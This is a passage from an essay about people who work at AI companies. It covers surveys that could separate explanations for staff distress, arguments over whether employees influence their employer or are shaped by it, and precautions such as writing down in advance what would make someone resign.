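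Researchers could separate the explanations by surveying staff anonymously when they join and every six months afterwards, and by following those who leave. The surveys should ask how distressed they are, whether they still think their company should build the technology, and what happened to any objections they raised. If distress fell after a company set up a safety forum but its launches and tests stayed the same, that would point to a buffer. If objections regularly stopped launches, even while staff remained distressed, deliberation would be the better explanation. If staff steadily stopped believing the company's reasons for building the technology, that would suggest a breakdown.

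To test for signalling, researchers would have to compare public statements with private messages. Lawsuits made this possible for tobacco companies and may one day do so for AI companies. Researchers could also check whether employees sound less alarmed in public once they have sold their shares.

### Who influences whom?

Many people who join an AI company with doubts hope to change it from within. Critics reply that people overestimate their influence on an employer and underestimate its influence on them, especially through money, power and prestige. When Bengio urged safety-minded staff to leave, he admitted that his love of the work had influenced him in a similar way.

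The opponents' argument is partly arithmetic. The total influence that people exert on each other must equal the total they receive, so if almost everyone at a company thinks they influence others more than others influence them, many are wrong. This doesn't show who is wrong, and a researcher whose method every team adopts might exert far more influence than she receives. Influence can also be good, as when a newcomer changes her mind because her colleagues know something she didn't.

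People who defend joining AI companies think the warning is overstated and could do harm by keeping useful people away. One safety researcher said that at 23 he agreed to work on a secret project, knowing it might distort his judgement. He said such risks are sometimes worth taking. He also thought it was sometimes good that staff had not put more pressure on Anthropic's leaders, because people in AI safety can hold strong but rather arbitrary views. His opponent replied that anyone who works for a company has a duty to keep checking how it uses their work.

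The opponents' claim about influence is plausible but untested at AI companies, and employees can take precautions either way. An employee can write down in advance what would make her resign, and show the list to friends outside the company. She can also live on much less than her salary, so that she could afford to leave. Daniel Kokotajlo risked almost $2 million in shares when he left OpenAI without signing a promise not to criticize it.

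A written list of reasons to resign can't force anyone to leave, but it makes a gradual change in standards easier to notice. An Anthropic engineer might have written in 2023 that she would resign if the company dropped its promise to pause. When it did so in February 2026, she would have had to leave or explain to her friends why she was staying, and they could have asked whether she would have accepted that explanation in 2023.
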